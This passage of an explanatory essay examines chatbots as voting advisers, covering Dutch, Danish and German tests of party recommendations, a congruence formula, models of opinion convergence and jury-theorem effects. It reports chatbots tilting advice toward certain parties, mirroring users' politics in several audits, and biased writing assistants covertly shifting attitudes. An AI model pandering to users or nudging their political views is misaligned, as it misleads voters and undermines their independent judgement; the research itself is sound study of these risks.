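
When given views typical of 15 parties, the chatbots spread their recommendations across the equivalent of only four to six. The true figure must be below the top of that range, because four of the 13 parties almost never came first.

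The actual vote was more spread out. International IDEA's *Parliamentary Elections, 29 October 2025* reports that D66 came first with 16.9%, ahead of the PVV with 16.8%. The sum of squared shares cannot exceed the largest share, so the effective number of parties in the election was at least 1/0.169, or 5.9. The highest estimate for the chatbots only reaches that minimum. The chatbots also seldom recommended D66, even though it came first, so they were not neglecting only fringe parties.

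The effective number doesn't show whether individual recommendations were right. A chatbot could recommend the wrong party to every voter and still spread its advice evenly. An electorate whose views cluster around two parties should get concentrated advice. The Dutch result is a problem because the advice was concentrated even though the profiles were spread evenly.

### Tests around Denmark's 2026 election

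In February and March 2026, Stephanie Brandl of the University of Copenhagen and two colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Google, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba's Qwen family. They ran two experiments, according to the university's press release, *Researchers*. In one, the models answered the questions in Danish candidate tests, which ask politicians to agree or disagree with policy statements. In the other, the models recommended parties to fictitious voters, whose views the researchers took from real candidates' answers.

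The models' own answers placed them at the centre or to its left, close to the Social Democrats and The Alternative, a green party. But they disproportionately recommended other parties, namely the left-wing Red–Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates and the right-wing Liberal Alliance. This suggests that the models don't simply recommend the parties they agree with. Some models never put the Conservatives, the Denmark Democrats or Venstre first.

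So a model's score on a political questionnaire does not reliably predict its voting advice. The results also cast doubt on the idea that chatbots simply favour the best-known parties, since Venstre is one of Denmark's oldest and most prominent. Perhaps the models favour parties with a distinctive profile because these are easier to link to a list of opinions. Venstre and the Conservatives have overlapping programmes, so a model could consistently prefer another party with similar policies to either of them.

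The press release gives no percentages, so the size of the bias is unclear. The researchers gave the models no background material, so the models had only what they had learned in training. A chatbot that searches the web might do better. But politicians' answers are probably more consistent than ordinary voters', which should have made the matching easier.

### Calculating the best match

To judge whether a recommendation suits a voter, researchers need a measure of fit. Atkinson and Saproza use congruence, which they calculate for each party *j* as

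Congruence*ⱼ* = −Σ *wᵢ* · |*xᵢ* − *zᵢⱼ*|

Here *xᵢ* is the voter's position on issue *i*, *zᵢⱼ* is party *j*'s position, and *wᵢ* is the weight the voter gives the issue. Positions run from 1 to 11 and weights from 1 to 5. A perfect match scores zero, and the score falls further below zero as disagreement grows, especially on issues the voter cares about.

Consider a voter and two imaginary parties.

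| Issue | Voter's position | Weight | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes and social services | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Immigration | 8 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Climate and economic growth | 6 | 1 | 8 | 6 |

Without the weights, Party B is closer. Its total distance from the voter is 0 + 3 + 0 = 3, compared with 2 + 0 + 2 = 4 for Party A. With the weights, the distances are

- Party A: (2 × 2) + (5 × 0) + (1 × 2) = 6
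- Party B: (2 × 0) + (5 × 3) + (1 × 0) = 15

Party A's congruence is therefore −6 and Party B's is −15, which makes A the better match. Party B holds the voter's exact position on two issues, but it is three points away on immigration, which matters most to this voter.

Some choices in the formula are open to dispute. In the German survey that Atkinson and Saproza used, an issue rated "not important at all" has a weight of 1, so it still counts a fifth as much as one the voter calls very important. A designer could reasonably set the lowest weight to zero.

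### Gemini's advice to 6,022 German voters

The survey followed Germany's February 2025 election, and 6,022 of its respondents said they had voted. Atkinson and Saproza gave Gemini 3 Flash these respondents' positions on the three issues in the table above and how much each issue mattered to them. They left out age, education, party loyalty and other personal details. Gemini processed the respondents in batches of 20 and had to name one party for each person.

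The researchers compared the chatbot's choices with the party each person had voted for and with the party whose positions best matched that person's views. To find the best match, they used party positions from the 2024 Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists place parties on scales. They call this benchmark the expert model.

Gemini chose a party that matched the respondent's views better than the one they had voted for in just over half of cases. It chose the same party in just over a third, and a worse match in about 12%. On average, the match improved by 7.84 points, equivalent to moving about one and a half points closer to the chosen party on an issue of maximum importance.

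These gains depend on the assumption that the three issues capture what a voter wants. After adjusting for other characteristics, the gains were about 9 to 10 points larger for people who had voted for Die Linke or BSW than for Christian Democrat voters. Those Die Linke and BSW voters may have chosen badly, or they may have cared about something the survey left out, such as BSW's opposition to sending weapons to Ukraine. In the second case, the apparent gain would mean giving up what mattered most to them. Atkinson and Saproza also caution that not everyone with a higher score would really have benefited.

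The comparison with the expert model is fairer because Gemini and the model used the same information about each voter. They chose the same party for 68% of respondents. But Gemini recommended the right-wing AfD to 29%, while the expert model recommended it to 19% or 20% (the paper gives both figures), and 15% had reported voting for it. Gemini recommended Die Linke to 2%, compared with 5% for the expert model, and hardly ever recommended BSW.

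Most of the extra AfD recommendations went to people whom the expert model matched with the Christian Democrats or the liberal FDP. Most of the missing Die Linke recommendations became recommendations for the Social Democrats. Gemini's errors therefore tended to stay on the same side of the political spectrum, though it also recommended the Christian Democrats to many people whom the expert model matched with the Social Democrats. Confusing parties on the same side can still have serious consequences, since the Christian Democrats ruled out governing with the AfD in 2025.

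Atkinson and Saproza suggest several possible causes. The AfD attracts heavy coverage, so it may be better represented in the training text. Gemini may also place the Christian Democrats closer to the centre on immigration than the experts do. Or Gemini's answers may reflect a different theory of voting, in which people prefer the party that takes the strongest stand on their side of an issue.

If the last possibility is right, some of the disagreement would be a matter of judgement rather than error. Suppose a voter is at 8 on an immigration scale whose midpoint is 6, one party is at 8 and another is at 11. The expert model ranks the first party higher because its distance from the voter is 0 rather than 3. A directional model multiplies the voter's distance from the midpoint by the party's. The first party then scores 2 × 2 = 4 and the second scores 2 × 5 = 10, so this model ranks the second,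 stricter party higher. Political scientists have long argued over which model describes voters better. A user who asks Gemini for advice doesn't know which model, if either, the answer follows.

When the researchers repeated the whole exercise, Gemini chose the same party for 85% of respondents. The other 900 or so would have received different advice the second time. But each party's overall share of the recommendations was almost identical in both runs, so the tilt towards the AfD was not due to chance.

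The estimated gain in congruence was 43% higher for people with the least interest in politics than for those with the most, and 32% higher for those with the least formal education than for those with the most. These groups gained more because their own votes had been further from their stated positions, not because Gemini gave them better advice. The gap between its choice and the best available match did not vary significantly with interest or education. Some people may also have had no settled opinion and picked a number because the survey required one. For them, a closer match to that number would not be much of an improvement.

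People asking for advice in ordinary conversation would probably get a less reliable match, because few state their views as numbers with weights attached. Atkinson and Saproza point out that earlier conversations with a chatbot could also affect its answer. They tested only Gemini, so the AfD result may not hold for ChatGPT or Claude.

### Is useful advice enough if nobody can inspect the rule?

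Atkinson and Saproza argue that chatbots could help the voters whom VAAs tend to miss. VAA users are mostly young, well educated and interested in politics, while chatbots are built into apps that a much wider public already uses. The evidence for this is mixed. De León, Votta and colleagues report in *Would you trust an AI to tell you who to vote for?* that 17.2% of people aged 18 to 34 in AlgoSoc's Dutch survey expected to ask AI for election advice, compared with 5.9% of those 55 and over. At least in age, the people who expect to ask AI are much like VAA users.

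Chatbots are also more flexible, because users can start with whatever matters to them, while a VAA covers only the issues its designers chose. Jianlong Zhu, a computer scientist at Saarland University, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that people who don't understand a VAA's statements click at random, and that a chatbot can explain the terms. Still, Zhu advises voters to ask chatbots about the parties rather than for a recommendation.

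The main objection is that nobody outside the company can see how a chatbot reaches its recommendation. In the worked example, Party B's supporters can see that their party lost 15 points on immigration, and they can challenge the party's placement or the weight. Gemini will explain a recommendation if asked, but the explanation is also generated text and may not reflect what produced the recommendation. Tests like the Dutch and German ones can reveal an overall tilt, but not why a chatbot recommended a particular party to a particular voter, and a new version of the model may behave differently.

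VAAs are not neutral either, since someone has to choose the statements and the formula. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens overstates the contrast with chatbots when it says that StemWijzer and Kieskompas do not give voting advice, because many users will treat the party at the top of the list as a recommendation. The important difference is that critics can examine how a VAA ranks the parties.

Openness also makes it easier to spot manipulation. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that current chatbots probably favour candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media. Campaigns have begun publishing more material in formats that chatbots seem more likely to draw on, such as bullet points. If this moves a candidate up a chatbot's list, neither the voter nor the rival campaign is likely to notice.

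Where a good VAA exists, voters can get much of the benefit of both tools by using a chatbot to understand the issues and the VAA to match them with a party. Naomi Kamoen of Tilburg University has helped develop a more controlled version for Dutch elections, a chatbot that explains political statements and terms using answers written by researchers. Combining the tools helps little with a ballot like Taylor's, which has dozens of local contests that few VAAs cover. But Velez points out that most voters won't spend hours researching such races, so without a chatbot they may just guess. Voters who use a chatbot for these races are safer asking it for each candidate's record on two or three issues they have chosen, checking the links for whatever would decide their vote, and making the final comparison themselves.

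## Do people who consult the same model come to hold the same views?

A few companies' models now answer election questions for many millions of people. If the answers lean the same way, the people who read them could come to hold the same opinions. In the Dutch tests of 2025, chatbots concentrated their voting advice on a few parties, which gives some reason for concern. But voters don't simply adopt what they read, and chatbots often adapt their answers to the user, which makes convergence less likely.

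### Average, spread and shared errors

Opinions converge when their spread falls, whatever happens to the average. Suppose five voters rate their support for a new tax at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 on a 100-point scale. If a chatbot raises each rating by five points, the average rises from 50 to 55, but the voters disagree as much as before. If the chatbot instead moves each rating a tenth of the way towards 50, the ratings become 14, 32, 50, 68 and 86. The average is still 50, but the spread has fallen.

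Voters can also come to share a factual error without their opinions converging. Suppose 1,000 voters look up a series of facts in sources that are wrong 10% of the time. If each voter uses a different source and the sources err independently, about 100 voters will be wrong about any one fact. If they all use the same chatbot and it answers consistently, all 1,000 will be wrong about one fact in ten and right about the rest. Using several chatbots doesn't necessarily prevent this, because they can make the same error, as most did on Arizona's signature deadline.

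### A simple model of convergence

Let *x* be a user's position on an issue and *m* the position that the chatbot's answers express. If the user moves a fraction *a* of the distance between them, the new position is

*x*′ = (1 − *a*)*x* + *am*

Since everyone moves towards the same point, the distance between any two users' views shrinks to (1 − *a*) of what it was. The variance, a measure of spread based on squared distances, shrinks to (1 − *a*)² of its old value. With *a* = 0.1, that is 0.81, so the variance falls by 19%.

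The average moves by *a* times the distance between the chatbot's position and the old average. If the chatbot's position is at the average, the average doesn't change, but the variance still falls by 19%. A centrist chatbot would therefore cause as much convergence as a biased one.

The effect on a whole population is much smaller, because most people don't use chatbots for elections. In October 2026, 8% of US adults told Pew that they did. If those users started with typical views, the variance in the population would fall by 8% of 19%, or about 1.5%. Any gap that opens between the users' average and everyone else's would add back less than 0.1% if the chatbot is one standard deviation from the average. AI summaries in search results reach far more people. If 60% of adults moved a tenth of the way toward the position in the summaries, the variance would fall by about 11%, though a few lines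 above the search results probably move people less than a conversation does.

Now suppose the chatbot mirrors the user. Instead of always expressing *m*, it expresses a mixture of the user's view and its own, *sx* + (1 − *s*)*m*, where *s* is the share it takes from the user. Putting this into the first equation in place of *m* gives

*x*′ = [1 − *a*(1 − *s*)]*x* + *a*(1 − *s*)*m*

The pull on the user drops from *a* to *a*(1 − *s*). When *s* is 1, the chatbot repeats the user's view, so opinions don't change. When *s* is above 1, it expresses a more extreme version of the user's view, and opinions spread out.

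| Share mirrored (*s*), with *a* = 0.1 | Variance among users | Variance in a population with 8% users |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −19% | −1.5% |
| 0.5 | −10% | −0.8% |
| 1 | No change | No change |
| 1.5 | +10% | +0.8% |

The model also shows that similarity between chatbots matters little for the first conversation but a great deal over years of use. Suppose half the users consult a chatbot one standard deviation to the left of the average and the other half consult one equally far to the right. After one round with *a* = 0.1, the variance of all users' views falls by 18%, almost as much as with a single chatbot. After 20 rounds, it falls by 98.5% with a single chatbot but only 21% with two, because each group's views move close to those of its own chatbot.

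These long-run figures assume that every change lasts and that everyone is equally easy to persuade, which are both unlikely. People with firm views are probably harder to persuade, and they also hear from friends, newspapers and campaigns.

### How alike are the models?

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that different models give similar answers. The researchers took 100 open-ended requests from real conversations, such as one for a metaphor about time, and gave each request 50 times to each of more than 70 models. They converted the answers into vectors and measured their similarity. Answers from different models to the same request had an average similarity of between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair of models, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both began a product description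 with "Elevate your iPhone with our".

Comparing these scores with those for unrelated answers makes the similarity look more remarkable than it is. Two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so they score high even if their ideas differ. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that 20% to 32% of answer pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, a level that Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of repetition. The original answers passed that level two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. But neither team collected human answers to the same requests, so their results don't show whether models' answers are more alike than people's. Schaeffer and colleagues were also able to make the answers more varied just by changing the prompt.

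In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers, which avoided the problem of scoring similarity. When told to name a tree, the models answered "oak" 95% of the time. In 28 of 96 categories, one word made up at least 80% of all answers. Published data on people's answers exist for 20 of these categories, and the models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of them. However, models that name the same tree may still disagree about political questions such as rent control.

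Deciding what matters in a document resembles what a chatbot does for a voter. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, had 18 models rank the sentences in 120 web documents by importance, then compared the top-ranked sentences with passages that people had highlighted for their own purposes. In a typical document of 70 sentences, each reader and each model picked 14. Two readers shared 4.1 of their picks, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 shared 8.7. Part of this overlap arises because readers and models all favour certain parts of a document. With that effect removed, a typical pair of models still agreed 2.3 times as much as a pair of readers.

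The comparison somewhat exaggerated how much more the models agreed with each other than the readers did, because the researchers used each model's top choices but a random selection of each reader's highlights. Treating both alike halved the gap in agreement between the GPT–Claude pair and the readers. If the pattern holds for manifestos, voters who ask different chatbots for a summary may still read about the same few pledges.

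Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured the variety of factual claims instead. They asked 27 models about 155 topics in 200 different wordings and split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims. After grouping claims that meant the same thing, they calculated

*D* = exp(−Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*)

where *pᵢ* is the share of claims in group *i*. Like the effective number of parties, *D* is highest when all groups are equally common, but it gives rare ones more weight.

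The most varied model, GPT-5, averaged 2,621. The top Google results on the same topics, up to 40 pages for each, averaged 3,110, which is 18.7% more. Letting models retrieve web pages made their claims considerably more varied. Newer models were generally more varied than older ones, but larger models were less varied than smaller ones. Wright and colleagues call the search baseline weak because it stops at 40 pages, but it overstates the variety that voters see when they search, since few people read 40 pages on a topic and people who enter the same search often click the same first result.

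This rise in variety can be real even though Nakayashiki and Watanabe found growing agreement between models. Wright's team measured how many different claims one model makes when people ask in many ways, while Nakayashiki and Watanabe measured whether different models make the same choice. On their adjusted scale, where two readers score 0.04, agreement rose from 0.056 for two models from 2024 to 0.178 for two from 2026. A newer model may contain more information and still rate importance much as other models do. The trend also varies by model family. In Parikh's test, GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conventional over successive releases, but the latest generation of Claude models became less so.

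Different models take only partly similar positions on politics. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) compared the positions that six chatbots took when writing about issues in Sweden's 2026 election. Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral had similar profiles, so their users would have met roughly the same positions. GPT more often gave a balanced text, and Grok differed from the others on several proposals about migration, crime and gender.

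Models' errors may be converging too. Goel and colleagues, cited by Nakayashiki and Watanabe, found that models' mistakes on multiple-choice tests grow more alike as the models become more capable. If this holds for election questions, better models will give fewer wrong answers, but when voters using different chatbots do get wrong answers, they will more often get the same ones.

### What experiments on people measured

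Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) argue in their review, *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, that similar models will make people more similar. Models favour common phrasings and viewpoints, people absorb these, and what people then write becomes material for later models. The evidence is strongest for writing style. The researchers cite, for example, falling stylistic variety on Reddit and in scientific papers. People can pick up the same writing style and still vote differently, so opinions need to be tested separately.

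The largest effect from an everyday tool comes from two experiments with 2,582 participants, summarised in the abstract of *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Science Advances). Participants wrote about a public issue while an AI assistant that the researchers had deliberately biased suggested how to continue their sentences. According to The Star's *AI can sway your opinion, even when you know it's biased*, the assistant leaned left on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms, and right on fracking and letting felons vote.

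PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that participants shown an AI assistant's suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than a control group. Attitudes shifted even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions. Reading similar arguments as ordinary text had a weaker effect. Most participants didn't notice the bias, and warning them about it made no difference.

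The abstract says attitudes "converged" towards the assistant's position, but the results are averages and don't show whether participants ended up closer to one another. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* raises the prospect of one biased model swaying an entire population, which would also be a shift in the average. An earlier experiment by Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, also found a shift in the average, among 1,506 people who wrote about whether social media is good for society.

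Ordinary chatbots have smaller effects. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment, published in PNAS Nexus, in which 1,912 Americans read summaries of two little-known events, a 1919 general strike in Seattle and student protests in 1968. They then rated their views on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). Those who had read GPT-4o's summaries, written in response to a neutral request, averaged 3.57, compared with 3.47 for those who had read Wikipedia.

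This experiment also compared only averages, and one can't calculate the pull *a* from those without knowing what position the chatbot expressed. If GPT-4o's summaries expressed a position of 4, an average shift of 0.10 means that readers moved 19% of the way towards it, and the variance in their views would have fallen by 34%. If the summaries expressed a position of 5, readers moved 6.5% of the way and the variance would have fallen by 13%. If every reader moved up by 0.10, the variance wouldn't have fallen.

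Other results from the same experiment show that a single value of *a* is too simple. When the researchers told GPT-4o to write from a liberal perspective, readers of all political leanings became more liberal. When they asked for a conservative perspective, the readers who became more conservative were mainly those who already leaned that way. That would push opinions apart, even though the readers had all seen the same text.

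One experiment, reported in *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), measured the spread of opinions. It assigned each of 4,088 Americans to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three quarters discussed a policy topic with their model, and the rest discussed travel. The models were not instructed to persuade anyone. Before and after the conversation, participants rated proposals from a set of 65 on a scale from 0 to 10.

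The researchers chose these proposals because earlier deliberative polls had covered them. In such a poll, randomly selected citizens read balanced briefings, talk in small groups and question experts. The ratings for the first row of the table come only from polls on US policy.

| Change from before to after | Conversation with a chatbot | Deliberative poll |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of opinions, US policy | +0.11 | −0.13 |
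| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | +0.03 | −0.31 |

People who talked to a chatbot ended up with views slightly further apart. On questions about AI policy, the standard deviation rose by a similar amount, 0.10. These increases were unlikely to be due to chance, but they were not clearly larger than the change in the group that discussed travel (*p* = 0.07). The results suggest that the conversations did not make opinions converge noticeably. If the standard deviation began at about 3 points, a pull of 0.1 without any mirroring would have lowered it by 0.3, but it rose slightly.

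Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the chatbots may have told users what they wanted to hear, but did not test this. Alternatively, some participants may have first chosen the midpoint because they had never thought about a proposal, then formed an opinion as they talked, which would widen the spread of opinions without any flattery. The six models had very similar effects on participants, so any political differences between the models mattered little in this study.

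Experiments with chatbots told to persuade help set an upper bound on *a*. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, in which chatbots argued for an assigned side of a political issue. Leading models moved opinion by about 9 to 12 points on a 100-point scale. If participants began at 50 on average and the chatbot argued for a position of 100, they moved 17% to 24% of the way there. About 40% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. At that rate, the lasting pull would be roughly 0.06 to 0.10.

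By that standard, an *a* of 0.1 is high for one ordinary conversation, because a chatbot answering a voter's question usually isn't trying to persuade them. Repeated conversations could have a larger effect, but nobody seems to have tested this over a campaign. Search engines had a similar effect in the British experiment by Luettgau and colleagues, so such shifts aren't unique to chatbots.

### Towards the centre or towards the user?

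Some evidence suggests that chatbots draw people with strong views towards the middle. MediaCat's *Will AI calm us all down a bit?* describes an analysis by John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times, based on the Cooperative Election Study, a large US survey. Across 61 policy questions, he found that the major chatbots tended to nudge users towards the political centre, whereas social media amplifies fringe views. In the terms of the model, the chatbots' own position would be near the middle and *s* would be below 1, so the spread should fall. But the users were simulated, so the analysis shows the direction in which chatbots push without showing whether real people change their views.

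Other tests show chatbots shifting their answers towards the user's politics. In *LLMs are ideological chameleons*, Soares, de Almeida and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models at the Brazilian university UNICAMP. They used LLMs to help write 56 pairs of opposing statements about Brazilian politics, then asked each model how far it agreed with each statement. The models answered under three conditions: with no information about the user, when told that the user identified with the left, and when told that the user identified with the right.

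The researchers combined the answers into a score from −4 (full agreement with the left) to +4 (full agreement with the right). All 21 models' scores moved towards the user's side. When the user was on the right, most models' scores changed from negative to positive. The shifts were often larger than the differences between models. Economic policy and public security produced the largest shifts, and corruption and democratic institutions some of the smallest. Google's Gemma 3 27B and OpenAI's GPT-5 nano shifted most, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B shifted least.

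In this unusually blunt test, the models received a label for the user's politics and had to choose one of five set phrases, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The label may have led some models to answer on the user's behalf. La Banca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence acts as an ‘ideological chameleon’ and may deepen political polarization*, writes that the models left out facts that conflicted with the user's views, but answers of one or two words can't show that. Soares and colleagues note that they measured the models' output, not its effect on people.

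Two other audits used something closer to conversation. *AI Pandering* (2026) had LLMs play users with different politics, who talked to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety without stating their ideology. In 60% to 90% of conversations, the chatbot moved towards the user's initial view. The chatbots also recommended different news sources to different users and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. The effect was strongest for users with extreme views. If chatbots send left-wing and right-wing voters to different sources, their opinions could move apart even when the chatbots' own answers are moderate.

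Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, found that mirroring depends heavily on the system and the topic. He ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems, in which the user revealed a political identity through small talk and then asked for an opinion. On abortion, the systems behaved very differently:

- GPT mirrored every kind of user.
- Grok agreed with conservatives but gave liberals a centrist answer.
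- Claude took a position with 35% of strongly conservative users, without adopting their view, and with almost nobody else.
- Google's Gemma refused to take a position with anyone.

In the simple model, GPT has an *s* near 1 on abortion, so its users would keep their existing views. Gemma gives its users no position to move towards. Grok could shift the average to the right and narrow the spread, because it would draw liberals to the centre while leaving conservatives in place. People with the same views could therefore have quite different experiences depending on which model they used. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems gave the same position whoever asked. The exception was Grok, whose answers shifted most towards the user's view when the user was sceptical of climate change.

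These patterns can change without notice. Timoneda found that an older version of Grok also accommodated liberals on abortion, but the newer version did not. A model can also adapt to a user's politics when the user hasn't mentioned politics in the current conversation. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), researchers gave ChatGPT typical Republican or Democratic opinions through its memory and custom instructions, then asked about unrelated topics. ChatGPT fitted its answers to the politics it had inferred. Without this information, its answers were most like those it gave left-leaning users.

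A chatbot can pander to its users and still moderate their views. For example, a voter might be at 90 on a 100-point scale and the chatbot's own position might be 50. If the chatbot mirrors 60% of the voter's view, it will answer at 74 (0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50). Researchers could correctly describe this answer as mirroring, because it has moved a long way towards the voter, and as moderating, because it is closer to the centre than the voter is. If the voter then moves a tenth of the way towards 74, they end up at 88.4. If all users responded this way, the variance of their views would fall by about 8%, compared with 19% if the chatbot answered everyone at 50.

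Researchers can tell whether *s* is above or below 1 only if they measure the user's position and the chatbot's answer on the same scale. The Brazilian test identified users only as left or right, so it can't show whether the models' answers were more or less extreme than the users' own views. The value of *s* probably differs by topic. Mirroring seems strongest on contested political questions and weakest where the facts are settled, so chatbots may make people's factual beliefs more alike without much reducing their political disagreements.

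### How to measure convergence among voters

No published study seems to have measured convergence among actual voters during an election. *DeliberationBench* comes closest, but its participants had one conversation on a topic the researchers chose.

Comparing voters who use chatbots with those who don't wouldn't show whether consulting the same model makes people's views more alike, because chatbot users are younger than other voters and their views may have been more or less varied to begin with. A better study would recruit voters months before an election and randomly assign them to three groups. The first would get free access to a chatbot and regular encouragement to use it for election questions. The second would get the same encouragement to use a different chatbot, and the third to use ordinary search or an official voter guide.

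The researchers would ask everyone's opinion on many issues at the start, just before the vote and some months later. They would compare the variance as well as the average, and count everyone in their assigned group whether or not they had used the tool. With participants' permission, they would also collect the conversations and place the chatbot's answers on the same scale as the users' opinions to estimate *a* and *s*. They would ask a few factual questions to check whether people who used the same chatbot made the same mistakes.

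Such a trial would have to be large, because changes in spread are harder to detect than changes in an average. For opinions that roughly follow a bell curve, the number of people each group needs is about

4 × (2.8 / ln *r*)²

where *r* is the variance in one group divided by the variance in the other. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. With *a* = 0.1 and no mirroring, *r* is 0.81 and each group needs about 700 people. With *a* = 0.02, which may be more realistic for occasional use, each group needs about 19,000. Measuring the same people before and after and combining many issues would reduce these numbers, but people who ignored the encouragement would increase them.

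Detecting convergence across the whole electorate would be harder still. Researchers would need to compare two surveys of more than 130,000 people each to detect a 1.5% fall in variance. Ordinary election polls, with one or two thousand respondents, are too small to detect it.

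## What would an election gain or lose if voters' views converged?

A large group can decide better than its members because their individual mistakes tend to cancel out. If many of them rely on the same source, they make the same mistakes, which no longer cancel.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a majority is more reliable than a single voter. His theorem makes three assumptions:

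- The group chooses between two options, one of which is correct.
- Every voter has the same chance of picking the correct option, and that chance is above 50%.
- Voters are right or wrong independently, so learning that one of them is right reveals nothing about the others.

The majority's chance of being right then rises with the number of voters (counting odd numbers only, to avoid ties) and approaches 100%.

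Suppose 101 people vote on which of two housing plans would do more to lower rents, and each has a 60% chance of being right. The majority is right if at least 51 of them are. The probability of that is the sum, for *k* from 51 to 101, of

C(101, *k*) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ

where C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters out of 101. It comes to about 98%.

Jury theorems assume that voters judge independently, and this is their hardest assumption to defend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that a secret ballot does not guarantee independence. Voters who never meet may have read the same misleading report, and if so, they tend to make the same mistake.

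### What one chatbot does to the majority

In 1989 Boland, Proschan and Tong modelled a shared influence by adding an opinion leader, whose judgement each voter copies with some probability. A popular chatbot can have the same influence. Suppose it is right 80% of the time, and each of the 101 voters has a 30% chance of copying its judgement and otherwise judges alone.

- When the chatbot is right, each voter is right with a probability of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 72%, and the majority is almost certain to be right.
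- When the chatbot is wrong, each voter is right with a probability of only 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%, and the majority is right about 5% of the time.

Overall, each voter is now right 66% of the time, up from 60%, but the majority is right only about 81% of the time (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.05), down from 98%. If voters were right 66% of the time but made their errors independently, the majority would be right more than 99.9% of the time, so the entire loss comes from shared errors.

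| Chance that a voter follows the chatbot | Each voter right | Majority of 101 right | Majority of millions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 98% | Almost 100% |
| 10% | 62% | 96% | Almost 100% |
| 20% | 64% | 87% | 80% |
| 30% | 66% | 81% | 80% |
| 50% | 70% | 80% | 80% |

In a large electorate, the drop comes suddenly. The other voters outvote a wrong chatbot as long as more than half of all voters are still right, which requires 0.6 × (1 − π) > 0.5, where π is the share who follow it. That holds while π is below one in six. Above that, the electorate is right only when the chatbot is, however many people vote. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, gives the general condition as

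π < Δ*p* / (1 + Δ*p*)

where Δ*p* is the gap between a voter's chances of picking the right and the wrong option, here 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Karge credits the discovery of such a threshold to Spiekermann and Goodin (2012), in *Courts of many minds*.

The threshold depends heavily on how well voters judge on their own. If they are right 70% of the time, a wrong chatbot can lead the majority to the wrong choice once 29% of voters copy it, but if they are right 51% of the time, 2% is enough. Only about 3% of US adults had asked a chatbot for help in choosing by October 2026, and they didn't all use the same one, so the share copying any one chatbot was probably below 2%.

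A seemingly weak correlation between voters is enough to cause this damage. If the chatbot is right with probability *q* and each voter with probability μ overall, Karge shows that the correlation between two voters is

ρ = π² *q*(1 − *q*) / (μ(1 − μ))

With 30% following the chatbot, the correlation between pairs of voters, ρ, is only 0.06. *Odds Law* (2026) converts this into an equivalent number of independent voters, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), which here reduces 101 voters to about 14. Even that is too optimistic, because a majority of 13 or 15 independent voters with 66% accuracy would be right about 90% of the time, compared with 81% in the example. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) notes that groups with the same correlation between pairs of voters can have very different majority accuracy. A single source that misleads many people at once is particularly harmful.

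### When voters already share their sources

The example assumes that a correct answer exists, that followers copy the chatbot's advice, and that everyone else judges independently. Voters didn't judge independently even before chatbots. They shared newspapers and broadcasters, and took positions because their party did, so an actual majority was never as reliable as 98%.

If 30% of the voters already copied a newspaper that is right 70% of the time, the majority would be right about 72% of the time. If they copied the chatbot instead, which is right 80% of the time, this would rise to 81%.

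Now suppose the same voters were divided equally between two newspapers, each right 70% of the time and making independent errors. The majority would be right about 88% of the time, because when only one paper is wrong, the other paper's readers and the independent voters often outvote its readers. Moving both groups to the chatbot would make each voter better informed but lower the majority's accuracy to 81%. Whether a chatbot helps or harms therefore depends on the variety of the sources it replaces as well as their quality.

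Some theorists take a more favourable view of shared influences. Estlund (1994), in *Opinion leaders, independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, argued that following opinion leaders can, under certain conditions, make individuals and the group more accurate without violating independence. The simplest such case would be every voter consulting a different adviser. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) replaced strict independence with weaker premises and concluded that large crowds can be wrong but still do better than small groups. The majority can also be more accurate than the average voter when votes are correlated, the case Ladha studied in 1992. In the chatbot example, the majority's accuracy is 81% and the average voter's is 66%.

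### What research on hiring adds

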